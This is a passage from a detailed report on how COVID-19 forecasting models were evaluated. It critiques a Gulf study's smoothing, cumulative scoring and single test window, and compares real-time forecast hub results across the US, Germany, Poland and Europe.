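| Error in the 7-day average | 1.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 8.6% | 10% |

The MAPE over the ten days is 7% instead of 10%. If the daily errors are random and independent, they also cancel within each average, and a typical daily error of 10% shrinks to about 3%. This cancelling is legitimate when the weekly level is the real target, but the result is not comparable with the error of a model that forecast raw daily counts.

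*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* also scores trailing 7-day averages, but it avoids the overlap by forecasting only 7 to 21 days ahead, so the forecaster knows none of the counts in those averages when making the forecast.

Centred averages cause a worse problem. The centred value for 10 March includes the counts for 11, 12 and 13 March, so a model trained "up to 10 March" is trained partly on counts from the first three test days. Of the 70 counts behind the ten test averages, 21 would again be in the training data, and 15 of those would be from after 10 March. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) lists smoothing a whole series before splitting it as a common form of data leakage, which is the use in training of information that a forecaster would not yet have. Rajab and colleagues do not state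 which kind of average they used, but it was probably trailing, because they worked in Python, where the usual data library computes trailing averages by default.

Smoothing may also have influenced the choice of lags. If x(t) is the count on day t and A(t) is its trailing 7-day average, then

A(t) − A(t−1) = [x(t) − x(t−7)] / 7

When a 7-day average is differenced, each daily count enters the series twice, once when it joins the average and again, with the opposite sign, when it drops out a week later. An autoregression can use this pattern through lags at or just after multiples of seven. For the UAE, the AIC had local minima at 8, 15, 22 and 29 lags, each a week apart, and also at 3, 10 and 26. Rajab and colleagues link the 29 lags to the delay of about 30 days between the peaks in cases and deaths, but the 7-day window may be part of the explanation.

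### Errors divided by a running total

The same forecast error of 200 cases is 10% of a daily count of 2,000 but only 0.05% of a running total of 400,000.

The running total was about 200 times the daily count in the UAE and about 1,000 times in Saudi Arabia. That is why Saudi Arabia's percentage error was six times the UAE's for new cases but almost the same for the running total. A percentage error on a running total depends heavily on how many past cases there were compared with current ones.

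Even a very poor forecast can have a small percentage error when scored on cumulative cases. Suppose a total of 400,000 cases grows by 2,000 a day, and a forecaster predicts no new cases for ten days. The MAPE is 100% for daily cases but only 2.7% for cumulative cases.

The Gulf study scored its forecasts even more leniently. Daily errors normally accumulate in a ten-day forecast of a running total. If the UAE forecasts had all missed by 7.45 cases in the same direction, the total would have been off by 7.45 cases on the first day and 74.5 on the tenth, an average of 41 cases, or about 0.009% of the total. The published error of 0.0017% instead matches a single day's error divided by the total, and the same is true for the other two countries and for deaths. Rajab and colleagues therefore appear to have added each day's forecast to the previous day's actual total. By that method, a forecast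 of zero new cases every day would have had an error of about 0.5% in the UAE and 0.1% in Saudi Arabia.

### One test of ten days

Testing a model on the ten days after a single forecast date gives evidence closer to one independent observation than to ten, especially with seven-day averages, whose neighbouring values share six of their seven daily counts. Hewamalage and colleagues call this a fixed-origin design, and it gives only one forecast per series at each horizon. The UAE test period began about six weeks after the country's winter peak in cases, so it included neither the rise nor the peak.

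A model can have a very small error in a short test by chance. Suppose a forecaster knew the true expected number of UAE cases, 2,130 a day, and reported counts varied only as much as independent random events do. The daily counts would have a standard deviation of √2,130, or about 46. Even this forecaster would miss the ten smoothed values by about 11 cases on average, whereas the VAR model missed by 7.45. Real counts vary more than independent events, because infections come in clusters and offices report in batches. The VAR model's small error was therefore partly luck, unless Rajab and colleagues updated the forecasts with new counts during the test.

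Researchers can address this problem with rolling-origin testing, which repeats the forecast from many successive dates. The training data can grow with each step (an expanding window), which suits short series, or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest days (a rolling window), which suits epidemics in which old relationships stop holding. With 200 days reserved for the first fit, the Gulf data would have allowed 23 weekly forecast dates between October 2020 and March 2021, a period that includes the UAE's winter peak.

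In *Empirical Evaluation of Alternative Time-Series Models for COVID-19 Forecasting in Saudi Arabia* (2021), Al-Turaiki, Almutlaq and colleagues used seven models to forecast Saudi running totals over three successive 28-day periods, from 12 January to 5 April 2021. The last period includes the ten days of the Gulf test. ARIMA produced the most accurate forecasts of confirmed cases in the middle period, and accuracy fluctuated between periods instead of improving steadily as the data grew. Testing only the middle period would have made ARIMA look better than it was over all three. Three periods are still few, and a much more thorough test was feasible, since Banholzer and colleagues used 51 weekly forecast dates.

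### Leakage and settings chosen on the test data

Leakage is widespread in research that uses machine learning. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. They distinguish eight types, including processing the training and test data together, using the test data to choose inputs, and training on data from after the test period. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Epidemic forecasting has no entry of its own, so the list doesn't show how common leakage is there.

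Kapoor and Narayanan also examined papers on predicting civil wars, in which complex models seemed far more accurate than logistic regression, a linear method. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantively better. Leakage could distort comparisons between LSTMs and linear models in the same way, since a flexible network can make more use of leaked information.

How much leakage lowers the measured error depends on how the model is tested. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained an LSTM with 64 units on daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017. In the leaky version, they cut the series into windows before splitting it, so windows on either side of a split shared days. In the clean version, they split first. With a single chronological split, leakage typically lowered the RMSE by less than 5%. With ten-fold cross-validation,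 which tests each tenth of the data in turn and trains on the rest, it lowered the RMSE by up to 20.5%, from 2.89 to 2.30 degrees. Even the clean version of cross-validation trains on days that come after most of the tested blocks. Chandra and colleagues' random split of the Indian data has the same weakness.

Hewamalage and colleagues explain that random splits can be valid for a pure autoregression whose errors are uncorrelated over time. Such splits are generally unsuitable for recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process a series in order.

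A researcher can also leak information by choosing settings after seeing the test errors, as happened with the activation function in the Turkish comparison. In *Empirical Quantitative Analysis of COVID-19 Forecasting Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021) show how much this could lower the reported error. They forecast cases and deaths in five US states with three types of model, with 3,750 possible combinations of settings for SARIMA alone, and scored the options on the last 7 or 28 days of data. For seven-day forecasts of cases, the best settings lowered a rescaled MAPE by 20% relative to average ones. The best of three training lengths lowered it by 22%, and the best type of model by 29%. They wanted to find out which decisions matter most, but reporting only the best combination would make those gains look like forecasting skill.

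Rajab and colleagues describe choosing the lag order before they describe splitting the data. If they calculated the AIC on the full year, the test days had some influence on the model. Ten days out of 366 can't have changed the AIC much, so this is probably a minor source of error compared with the smoothing and the single window.

### Forecasts that trail the last value

One-day-ahead forecasts often look excellent on a graph. Suppose cases grow by 7% a day, which doubles them in about ten days. A naive forecast that repeats yesterday's count is 6.5% too low each day, and its curve looks almost identical to the real one, shifted by a day. Ten days ahead, the same method is 49% too low. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that readers tend to judge the horizontal gap between such curves, whereas the error is the vertical gap. They recommend a scatter plot of forecasts against outcomes, which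 removes the time axis, and above all a comparison with the naive forecast.

Readers often can't tell which forecast horizon a graph or error refers to. *Forecasting COVID-19 daily cases using phone call data (2020)* notes that some early studies did not make clear how they generated and evaluated their forecasts, and the Mexican comparison of VAR and LSTM does not state its horizon.

Rajab and colleagues report that the UAE forecasts "match almost perfectly with the actual numbers", but they don't compare them with a naive baseline, such as carrying forward the value for 10 March. If the smoothed count drifted by 1% a day during the test, that baseline would have had a MAPE of about 5.5%, and the VAR's 0.35% would be a large improvement. If the count drifted by less than 0.1% a day, the baseline would have done about as well as the VAR.

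### Revised data and rivals from other papers

Retrospective tests also use counts that officials have had time to correct. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, training and forecasting with finalised data made average scores look up to 10% better than with the data available on each forecast date. It also changed the ranking of models. Two models that used different sources of medical insurance claims performed about equally on finalised data, but one was clearly better on the data available at the time because its source needed fewer severe revisions. Rajab and colleagues retrieved their data on 1 April 2021, after the test period had ended, so both their training and test data could include corrections made in the meantime.

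Rajab and colleagues base their claim to outperform the literature on errors copied from other papers. One is a MAPE of 16.01% for daily cases in Malaysia in April 2020, from an ARIMA(0,1,0) model, which is essentially the naive baseline. The others are for running totals in places such as Brazil, the United States and South Korea, and range from 0.128% to more than 5%. The 0.128% is for China in June 2020, when the total had barely moved for weeks. A forecast of zero new cases in Saudi Arabia, scored as in the Gulf study, would have had a lower error than any of these. Rajab and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not ideal" because the studies differ, but still call it a useful benchmark.

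They also made a fairer comparison, between the VAR and an autoregression of 30 lags on the same UAE data. The autoregression's error on the running total was 0.0063%, or about 28 cases in daily terms, against 0.0017%, or about 7 cases, for the VAR. Both models had the same smoothing, dates and scoring, so none of those can explain the gap. This is the study's best evidence that modelling cases and deaths together helps.

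Rajab and colleagues report this comparison only for cases in one country, over ten overlapping days. They don't report it for deaths, where a VAR should help most, or for the other two countries.

### The minimum test

Other fields face the same problem. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts (2026)*, which proposes evaluation standards for forecasts aimed at small farmers, asks for comparison with simple baselines and leading open-source models. It also asks developers to describe exactly how they separated the training and test data, and to disclose any model selection or tuning on the test data. An epidemic forecasting paper that claims one model is better than another should meet at least these conditions:

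1. The researchers split the series by date before they scale it or choose inputs, and any smoothing uses only past values.
2. They choose lag orders, network sizes and training lengths on a validation period that ends before the test begins, and they disclose any exceptions.
3. They forecast from many dates, covering rises, peaks and declines, and report the error separately for each horizon.
4. They score new cases or deaths instead of running totals. If they use 7-day averages, they score only forecasts at least seven days ahead.
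5. They test the last-value baseline and a simple autoregression on the same places, dates and horizons, and tune the autoregression as carefully as their own model.
6. They use the counts published by each forecast date or, where no archive exists, state that they used revised data.

Rajab and colleagues could have met the first five conditions with the data they already had.

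## How accurate were they in real-time forecasting?

Most of the evidence on real-time accuracy comes from a University of Virginia team that ran several models side by side, and from the US Forecast Hub and its counterparts in other countries.

### Six models in every US county

From August 2020 to January 2021, Adiga and colleagues at the University of Virginia forecast weekly cases in US counties one to four weeks ahead. Every week they refitted six models to the same Johns Hopkins counts, smoothed over seven days. Because one team ran all the models for the same places and dates, this is the closest we have to a fair real-time comparison of ARIMA and LSTM models.

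| Model | What drives the forecast | Data for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | the county's own last seven values, in logarithms | latest 8 weeks |
| Spatial autoregression | the same, plus past values from other counties in the state | latest 8 weeks |
| ARIMA | the county's own past values and errors | latest 10 weeks |
| LSTM | a three-week window of past values | all counties in the state |
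| Ensemble Kalman filter | 100 simulated versions of the epidemic | weekly running totals |
| SEIR | the recent transmission rate, carried forward | the county's reported cases |

The spatial autoregression is a VAR in form and uses the stepwise selection described earlier. It models only cases, linking those in different places, so its results don't show how well a VAR can forecast deaths from earlier cases, which should be a VAR's main advantage.

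The ensemble Kalman filter runs its 100 simulations forward by a week, then shifts them towards the new count. The shift is larger when the simulations differ widely, because the new count then deserves more weight than they do. The SEIR model estimates a transmission rate for each day from reported cases, then holds the rate at its average over the latest 14 days, so its forecasts assume that current behaviour will continue.

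Each week's data ran through Saturday, and the combined forecast excluded any model that had not finished running by 8 p.m. on Sunday. If a forecast exceeded the county's population, the team rejected it and reran the model.

Adiga and colleagues scored 22 weeks of forecasts for 3,142 counties, leaving out places with ten or fewer cumulative cases. The six models had similar mean absolute errors over the whole period, and the LSTM had no clear advantage over the linear models. In the retrospective test on Mexican data, by contrast, the LSTM's error was less than half the VAR's.

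This average mostly reflects large counties. A 10% error in a county with 50,000 weekly cases adds 5,000 to the total error, as much as 10% errors in 2,500 counties with 20 cases each. The comparison also has no last-value baseline, so it cannot show whether any of the six models did better than repeating the latest count.

### How the Virginia team combined the models

Adiga and colleagues combined the six forecasts by Bayesian model averaging, separately for each county. The method treats the next count y as a draw from one of K models, without knowing which one:

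p(y) = w₁ g(y | f₁, σ₁) + … + w_K g(y | f_K, σ_K)

Here fₖ is the forecast of model k, and g is a normal curve centred on that forecast with standard deviation σₖ. The weight wₖ is the estimated probability that model k is the best, and the weights add up to 1. The central forecast is the weighted average of the individual forecasts.

Expectation-maximisation estimates the weights from past forecasts by repeating two steps. The first step divides the credit for each past week among the models, in proportion to each model's weight times the height of its curve at the actual count. The second step sets each model's new weight to its average share of the credit and re-estimates its standard deviation from its errors.

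Suppose that two models start with weights of 0.5 and standard deviations of 10 cases, and that their last three forecasts missed by these amounts:

| Week | Error of model A | Error of model B | A's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 0.98 |

A's new weight is its average share, 0.81. A second round raises the weight to 0.94 and a third to 0.98. Three good weeks are enough to give one model almost all the weight, so the leading model can change quickly even when no model is consistently better. Adiga and colleagues acknowledge that the result can also depend on the starting values.

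The leading model changed over time. In August 2020, each of the six models led in a similar number of counties. ARIMA led most often in November and the SEIR model in December. The LSTM improved relative to the other models in the later months, perhaps because it had more data to learn from. The combined forecast was about as accurate as the best single model over the whole period, and its error varied less from week to week than that of most other models.

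To measure how much each model contributed, Adiga and colleagues removed one model at a time, retrained the weights and compared the errors. They report results for four counties with many cases, and for each county they removed the model that most often had the highest weight there.

| County | Most frequent leader | Weeks with the top weight | Reported change in MAE without it | Implied error, as a multiple of the original |
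|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa, Arizona | SEIR | 8 | 1,576% | 17 |
| Los Angeles, California | spatial autoregression | 10 | 1,679% | 18 |
| San Bernardino, California | ARIMA | 11 | 999% | 11 |
| Kings (Brooklyn), New York | LSTM | 10 | 2,085% | 22 |

If the six models were equally good, each would lead in about four of the 22 weeks, so 8 to 11 weeks is considerably more than expected. But neighbouring weeks share much of the data behind their weights, so this is weaker evidence than the same count from independent weeks would be.

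The printed formula for the percentages subtracts the error after the removal from the error before it and divides by that earlier error, so it can never give more than 100%. The figures make sense only with the sign reversed, as in the last column.

Even then, one very bad forecast could produce a multiple of 17, so the figure does not show that the SEIR model was 17 times as accurate as the others in Maricopa. Suppose that the full combination missed by an average of 1,000 cases a week. If the reduced combination did equally well in 21 weeks but was 350,000 cases too high in one other week, its mean error would be almost 17,000. The population check would not have caught that forecast, because Maricopa has more than four million people. Adiga and colleagues attribute the losses to very poor forecasts in counties with many cases. The experiment therefore suggests that a combination with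 fewer models is more prone to occasional very large errors, but it is a poor measure of any model's usual contribution.

The Virginia team later contributed similar models to a hub for India. *A Multi-Team Multi-Model Collaborative COVID-19 Forecasting Hub for India* (Adiga, Hurt and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the hub, in which four teams ran ten models for the country and its states over 44 weeks, from October 2021 to August 2022. This time, the Virginia team trained one LSTM on all the states to avoid overfitting. The median of the submitted forecasts was close to the best model in accuracy at every horizon, while the accuracy of individual models varied from week to week. After the Omicron wave, fewer teams submitted forecasts and the median became less stable.

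### US death forecasts

The largest evaluation covers forecasts of weekly deaths in the 50 US states. Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, including only models with complete submissions in at least 47 of those weeks. The table shows a selection, with scores relative to the last-value baseline.

| Model | Relative WIS | Relative MAE | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
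|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.70 | 47% | 86% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 0.75 | 0.82 | 41% | 84% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 0.72 | 22% | 52% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.78 | 0.80 | 42% | 77% |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 1.02 | 0.85 | 11% | 34% |
| UMich-RidgeTfReg | 1.18 | 1.08 | 34% | 63% |
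| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 1.21 | 9% | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 2.74 | 46% | 87% |

The 2020–21 version of CMU-TimeSeries, the entry closest to the linear models discussed so far, made about 22% less error than the baseline in real time. It comes from Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon University forecasting group that also built the three-lag autoregression for US hospital regions. Delphi's review of the 2024–25 season lists autoregressive models with lags of 0 and 7 days among the methods behind CMU-TimeSeries. The 2020–21 version was probably an autoregression too, and Cramer and colleagues count it among the models that used cases to forecast deaths. If so, it resembled the deaths equation of a VAR.

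GT-DeepCOVID, a deep-learning system from the Georgia Institute of Technology, had about 25% less error. Its score is only indirect evidence about LSTMs because it is not a plain LSTM trained on past counts. Still, the gap between the two is small compared with the differences in many retrospective tests.

Ten of the 28 models had a relative WIS of 1 or more. One is the baseline itself, and another, CEID-Walk, is a random walk that makes nearly the same forecast. The other eight were more elaborate but did no better than repeating last week's number of deaths. Their teams submitted forecasts for most of the pandemic's first 18 months, so the models in the many retrospective studies that never tested this baseline may not beat it either.

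Real-time errors were far larger than the errors below 1% in some retrospective studies. The United States reported roughly 690,000 COVID-19 deaths over the evaluation period, or about 175 per state per week. The lowest average WIS of any model was 24.9 deaths one week ahead and 39.9 four weeks ahead, or about 14% and 23% of that weekly average.

More models beat the baseline at longer horizons. Eleven had a lower average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. The baseline's average WIS almost doubled, from 35.8 to 70.1, because deaths often changed a lot in a month. Deaths are easier to forecast one week ahead, but the baseline, which repeats last week's number, is also harder to beat.

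#### Coverage

Most teams were overconfident. Only three of the 28 models had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes, and three others had 95% intervals that contained fewer than 35%. The ensemble was the only model whose 50% and 95% intervals both contained outcomes about as often as stated.

Overly narrow intervals alone can cancel out the benefit of a good central forecast. Covid19Sim-Simulator had 15% less absolute error than the baseline, but its 95% intervals contained only 34% of outcomes, and its relative WIS was slightly worse than the baseline's. USC-SI_kJalpha's intervals were also much too narrow, but its central forecasts were accurate enough to keep its relative WIS at 0.75. Epiforecasts-ensemble1 had reasonable coverage but the worst score in the table, because its central forecasts had 2.7 times the baseline's absolute error, possibly because of a few extreme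 forecasts. For all but one of the 28 models, the mean WIS was higher than the median, which suggests that occasional large errors raised the averages.

#### Ranks

Model rankings changed greatly from one forecast to the next. Cramer and colleagues ranked the models for each of 17,006 combinations of place, week and horizon, and every model was the best for some of them. Some models, such as JHUAPL-Bucky, usually ranked near the top or the bottom. Their prediction intervals were narrow, so they scored very well when the outcome fell inside the interval and very badly when it did not.

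The ensemble was the only model in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts, yet it made the best forecast less often than any other model. This is because a median of many forecasts is rarely at the extreme that turns out to be right. The Virginia team compared its combination with four other county-level entries in the Forecast Hub, including the hub's ensemble, by counting how often each ranked first. The combination was in the top three of the five at every horizon, but counting first places penalises steady forecasts, so it is a poor measure of average accuracy.

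Accuracy also varied by place. Only the ensemble beat the baseline in all 55 locations. Its relative WIS ranged from 0.4 in places such as New York to 0.9 in places such as Vermont, where weekly deaths were few. US case forecasts were much less reliable than death forecasts, particularly when cases were changing quickly.

### Germany and Poland

Researchers in Germany and Poland removed another source of bias by registering their study before the forecasts began. Their protocol, published on 8 October 2020, specified the main ensemble method and the scores, so they could not later choose the measure or ensemble that gave the best result. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) reports the second part of the study, which covered 12 weekly forecasts by 15 models from January to March 2021. A team that skipped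 a week received the worst score of any model for that week, so teams gained no advantage by skipping difficult weeks.

None of the 15 was an ARIMA, VAR or LSTM model, but the organisers added three simple reference models. One repeated the last value. Another extended the latest weekly growth rate if the last three counts had all risen or all fallen, and otherwise predicted a plateau. The third was an exponential smoothing model that standard software fitted automatically. The table shows the mean WIS of each at the national level, alongside that of the median ensemble.

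| Target | Last value | Extended growth | Exponential smoothing | Median ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, cases, 1 week | 7,953 | 5,715 | 10,281 | 4,660 |
| Germany, cases, 2 weeks | 17,330 | 14,679 | 22,026 | 12,734 |
| Germany, deaths, 1 week | 277 | 269 | 263 | 150 |
| Germany, deaths, 2 weeks | 525 | 490 | 601 | 225 |
| Poland, cases, 1 week | 9,736 | 5,992 | 7,787 | 4,403 |
| Poland, cases, 2 weeks | 22,709 | 22,165 | 21,510 | 16,241 |
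| Poland, deaths, 1 week | 167 | 190 | 232 | 103 |
| Poland, deaths, 2 weeks | 275 | 284 | 362 | 137 |

Exponential smoothing beat the last-value baseline in only three of the eight rows. In Turkey in April 2020, by contrast, a damped version of the same method was the most accurate method in a retrospective test on running totals. With 12 forecasts per row, chance may explain some of the differences, but exponential smoothing had no reliable advantage over the baseline here.

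The crude growth rule was better than exponential smoothing in six of the eight rows. Cases moved in one direction for long stretches of early 2021, which suits a rule that extends the latest trend. For deaths, the ensemble was much more accurate than all three references. Its WIS two weeks ahead was 57% lower than the baseline's in Germany and 50% lower in Poland, compared with 27% and 28% for cases. Many teams could use cases and hospital data to anticipate deaths, whereas the three references used only past deaths. A VAR with cases and deaths would similarly add case data to an ARIMA model of deaths.

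The case forecasts look worse when the two parts of the study are combined, because the first part covered the autumn of 2020. The ensemble did not beat the last-value baseline for cases three or four weeks ahead. Its 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. Its intervals for deaths contained close to the stated share of outcomes, even four weeks ahead.

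Bracher and colleagues also tested an ensemble that weighted each model by its recent accuracy. It did not clearly improve on the plain median, and the weights fluctuated a lot. The models' relative accuracy probably changed too quickly for past scores to be a good guide. Changes in which model was most accurate in the Virginia system also suggest this.

### The European hub

Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, evaluated forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. They compared 29 models with the hub's ensemble, scoring each model separately for every country, target and horizon. The median relative WIS was 0.71 for the ensemble and 1.04 for the individual models, so a typical individual model did slightly worse than repeating the last count.

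The ensemble's median relative WIS worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead for cases, but only from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths. Its case forecasts also became overconfident at longer horizons. According to Sherratt and colleagues, cases are harder to forecast because one infection usually leads to the next in less than a week, so a four-week forecast depends on infections that have not happened yet. They add that deaths lag infections by a variable time, which smooths the series, and that death counts contain fewer errors.

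These scores somewhat overstate how accurate the forecasts were in real time, because Sherratt and colleagues excluded forecasts made around any count that a later release changed by more than 5%. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a hospital planner would have had to use those forecasts too.

### Why hub scores cannot rank types of model

The US table does not show whether deep learning (0.75) forecasts better than autoregression (0.78), because the two entries differed in much more than their equations. Each team chose its own inputs, training period, corrections for reporting errors and method for producing intervals, and each skipped different weeks. Some teams changed their models during the evaluation. Relative WIS adjusts for the difficulty of the forecasts a team made, but not for any of these choices.

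The spread within each type is also much larger than that gap. Karlen-pypm and UCLA-SuEIR both divide the population into compartments, but they scored 0.64 and 1.37. UMich-RidgeTfReg, whose name indicates a ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), scored 1.18, far worse than CMU-TimeSeries. Some of the top models represented transmission, and others mainly extrapolated trends.

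Cramer and colleagues explain that the hub collected operational forecasts, not experiments in which a team adds or removes one feature and keeps the rest fixed. Comparing groups of submitted models would not separate the effect of model type from the effect of how each team built and checked its model. The European data have the same limit, since Sherratt and colleagues had only short method descriptions and did not record whether teams changed their methods.

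The Virginia system comes closer to a controlled comparison because one team used the same counts and deadlines for all six models. But the training periods differed, and the team trained the LSTM on data from a whole state and ARIMA on data from one county. A fair test would give each type of model the same inputs, regions and tuning effort, then run them all in real time for several waves.

### What the hubs collect now

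The original US COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped accepting case forecasts in February 2023, stopped producing death ensembles that March and closed to all submissions on 1 May 2024. The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics now runs a successor. The CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that teams forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. Since June 2025 they can also forecast the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. The CDC prefers admissions to deaths because deaths have become rarer and hospitals can respond to a forecast surge by adding staff or delaying operations. The official forecast is still the median of the submitted forecasts.

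Simple autoregressions have performed well in the new hub. In its review of 2024–25, Delphi reports a mean WIS of 35.2 for the COVID-19 ensemble, the best score among models with enough submissions. UMass-ar6_pooled was next, at 37.8. Judging by its name, it is a simple autoregression with six lags and coefficients shared between places. CMU-TimeSeries scored 44.8, partly because its first forecasts of the season averaged a linear trend with the seasonal pattern of past years, and the wave came later than in those years.

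The scores varied widely around these averages, and their standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The season was also mild, and some states had no clear wave, so it was not a severe test. Delphi's best COVID-19 model in the review was another autoregression, which added emergency department data and trained only on the same part of earlier seasons. It scored better than the hub's ensemble, although Delphi had been testing it on past data and did not submit it under its own name.

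For 2025–26, Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) charts the accuracy of 20 COVID-19 entries up to February 2026, including autoregressive models, DeepOutbreak and an ensemble from Google. Linear models also remain in use for influenza, and the forecasts that CDC (2026) published in mid-February include one from NIH-Flu_ARIMA. That winter's influenza ensemble combined up to 37 forecasts from 29 groups, and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) notes that accuracy had declined when admissions changed rapidly. CDC has also added an ensemble for respiratory syncytial virus (*RSV Ensemble Forecasts*, 2026).

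The official forecast has a wide uncertainty range even in a quiet period. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2025), last updated in October 2026, predicts about 3,600 hospital admissions for the week ending 24 October 2026, with a 95% interval from 2,500 to 5,800. The latest reported week, two weeks earlier, had 3,800 admissions, though late reports could still raise that number.

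## What makes the forecast error large or small?

Uncertainty about the growth rate probably accounts for much of the width of the CDC's interval for October 2026. Infections multiply, so a small error in the estimated growth rate compounds with every day of the forecast.

### Horizon

Cases that grow at a rate r per day multiply by e^(rh) over h days. If the forecaster's growth rate is wrong by 0.05 a day, the forecast is wrong by a factor of e^(0.05h):

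| Days ahead | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast wrong by a factor of | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

An error of 0.05 a day is the difference between cases that double every two weeks and cases that stay level.

In *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2023), Du, Dong and colleagues used an LSTM to forecast weekly cases in all 50 US states for 52 weeks from August 2020, with the data available on each forecast date. The average percentage error rose from 22% one week ahead to 32% at two weeks, 44% at three and 57% at four.

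These errors grew more slowly than compounding alone would imply. If the forecast growth rate were wrong by a constant amount, a 22% overestimate after one week would become about 120% after four. Part of the first week's error is probably reporting noise, which does not compound. Growth rates also tend to drift back towards zero, which offsets some of the error, and an underestimate cannot exceed 100%.

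Du and colleagues' LSTM uses each forecast to make the next one, and a second branch of the network forecasts inputs such as mobility. Errors in the input forecasts therefore accumulate along with errors in the case forecasts.

Prediction intervals need to widen as the horizon grows. If the only uncertainty is a constant but unknown growth rate, a four-week interval should be four times as wide on a logarithmic scale as a one-week interval. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected weekly forecasts from a small crowd of researchers and volunteers, who widened their intervals far too little. The crowd's 90% intervals for cases contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead.

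Errors on cumulative totals also grow with the forecast horizon, but they start much lower. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports a median error for cumulative deaths of 1.0% one week ahead and 26.9% twelve weeks ahead.

### Population size

Even a perfect model would miss the actual count, as in the UAE example, because the count varies by chance. Even if infections were independent, a count with an expected value of n would have a standard deviation of √n, which is 1% of the count for 10,000 cases, 10% for 100 and 20% for 25.

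In the summer of 2021, weekly cases in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont fell below 50, a level at which this noise alone is at least 14%. Du and colleagues found large percentage errors in those states, but the largest errors in case counts were in California, New York and Florida. A ranking of states by accuracy therefore depends heavily on the measure. In *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, county population was among the local features that helped explain how well the models performed.

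Small counts also create false alarms. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* defines a hotspot as a region where cases rose by at least 25% in a week. A place with an expected 30 cases every week will show such a rise by chance about one week in five. The researchers excluded places with few recent cases from the hotspot test to avoid such arbitrary classifications.

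Training on several places together gives a model more data for fitting its weights, but it cannot remove the noise in the outcome. Nikparvar, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-temporal prediction of the COVID-19 pandemic in US counties*, trained an LSTM on random samples of between 1% and 100% of US counties, ten times for each sample size. Larger samples reduced the error and the spread between runs, more consistently for deaths than for cases.

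A model trained on pooled data from many places can forecast poorly for a place whose wave is out of step with the others. In Du and colleagues' study, forecast errors two to four weeks ahead were larger in the Midwest than in the Southeast. The autumn 2020 wave reached the Midwest early, and cases there began to fall while they were still rising elsewhere. Because the network learned from all the states at once, its forecasts followed the pattern in most states.

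### Late, revised and redefined data

An error in the latest count affects a model that extends recent growth more than it affects the last-value baseline. Suppose a laboratory backlog inflates this week's count by 10%. The baseline is 10% too high at every horizon. A model that assumes the latest growth rate will continue starts 10% too high and also overestimates each week's growth factor by 10%, so its forecast is 61% too high after four weeks. If the model instead assumes that each week's growth is 80% of the previous week's, as in the earlier VAR example, the forecast is still 38% too high.

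Such spikes can stay in the data for weeks. In the hospital region around Charlotte, North Carolina, one remained in the published case rate until 19 October 2020, when a correction lowered it and also changed the earlier values. Any model fitted before then was trained on a surge that was partly an artefact.

Predictable revisions are easier to handle than erratic ones. US case counts arrived after about a day, but officials revised them erratically. Medical insurance claims arrived three to five days late and then changed for weeks in a fairly regular pattern, which a nowcasting model could learn. Survey responses arrived two days late and hardly changed afterward.

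Holidays also distort the counts. In early January 2021, all the methods that Bosse and colleagues compared predicted a fall in German deaths two to three weeks too early. They suggest that an unexpected drop in reported deaths in December caused the error in one of their models, and that low case reports around Christmas may have caused it in the others. When deaths did not fall as predicted, the human forecasters and one of the models overcorrected and forecast too many deaths.

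The data that a forecast is meant to predict can be redefined after the forecast is made. In August 2022, Johns Hopkins University switched its UK series from deaths within 28 days of a positive test to deaths with COVID-19 on the certificate, and revised the whole history to match. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) reports that the counts available in 2021 were lower on average than the revised ones. A retrospective test on the revised series therefore has a different target from forecasts made at the time.

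### Variants, lockdowns and the training window

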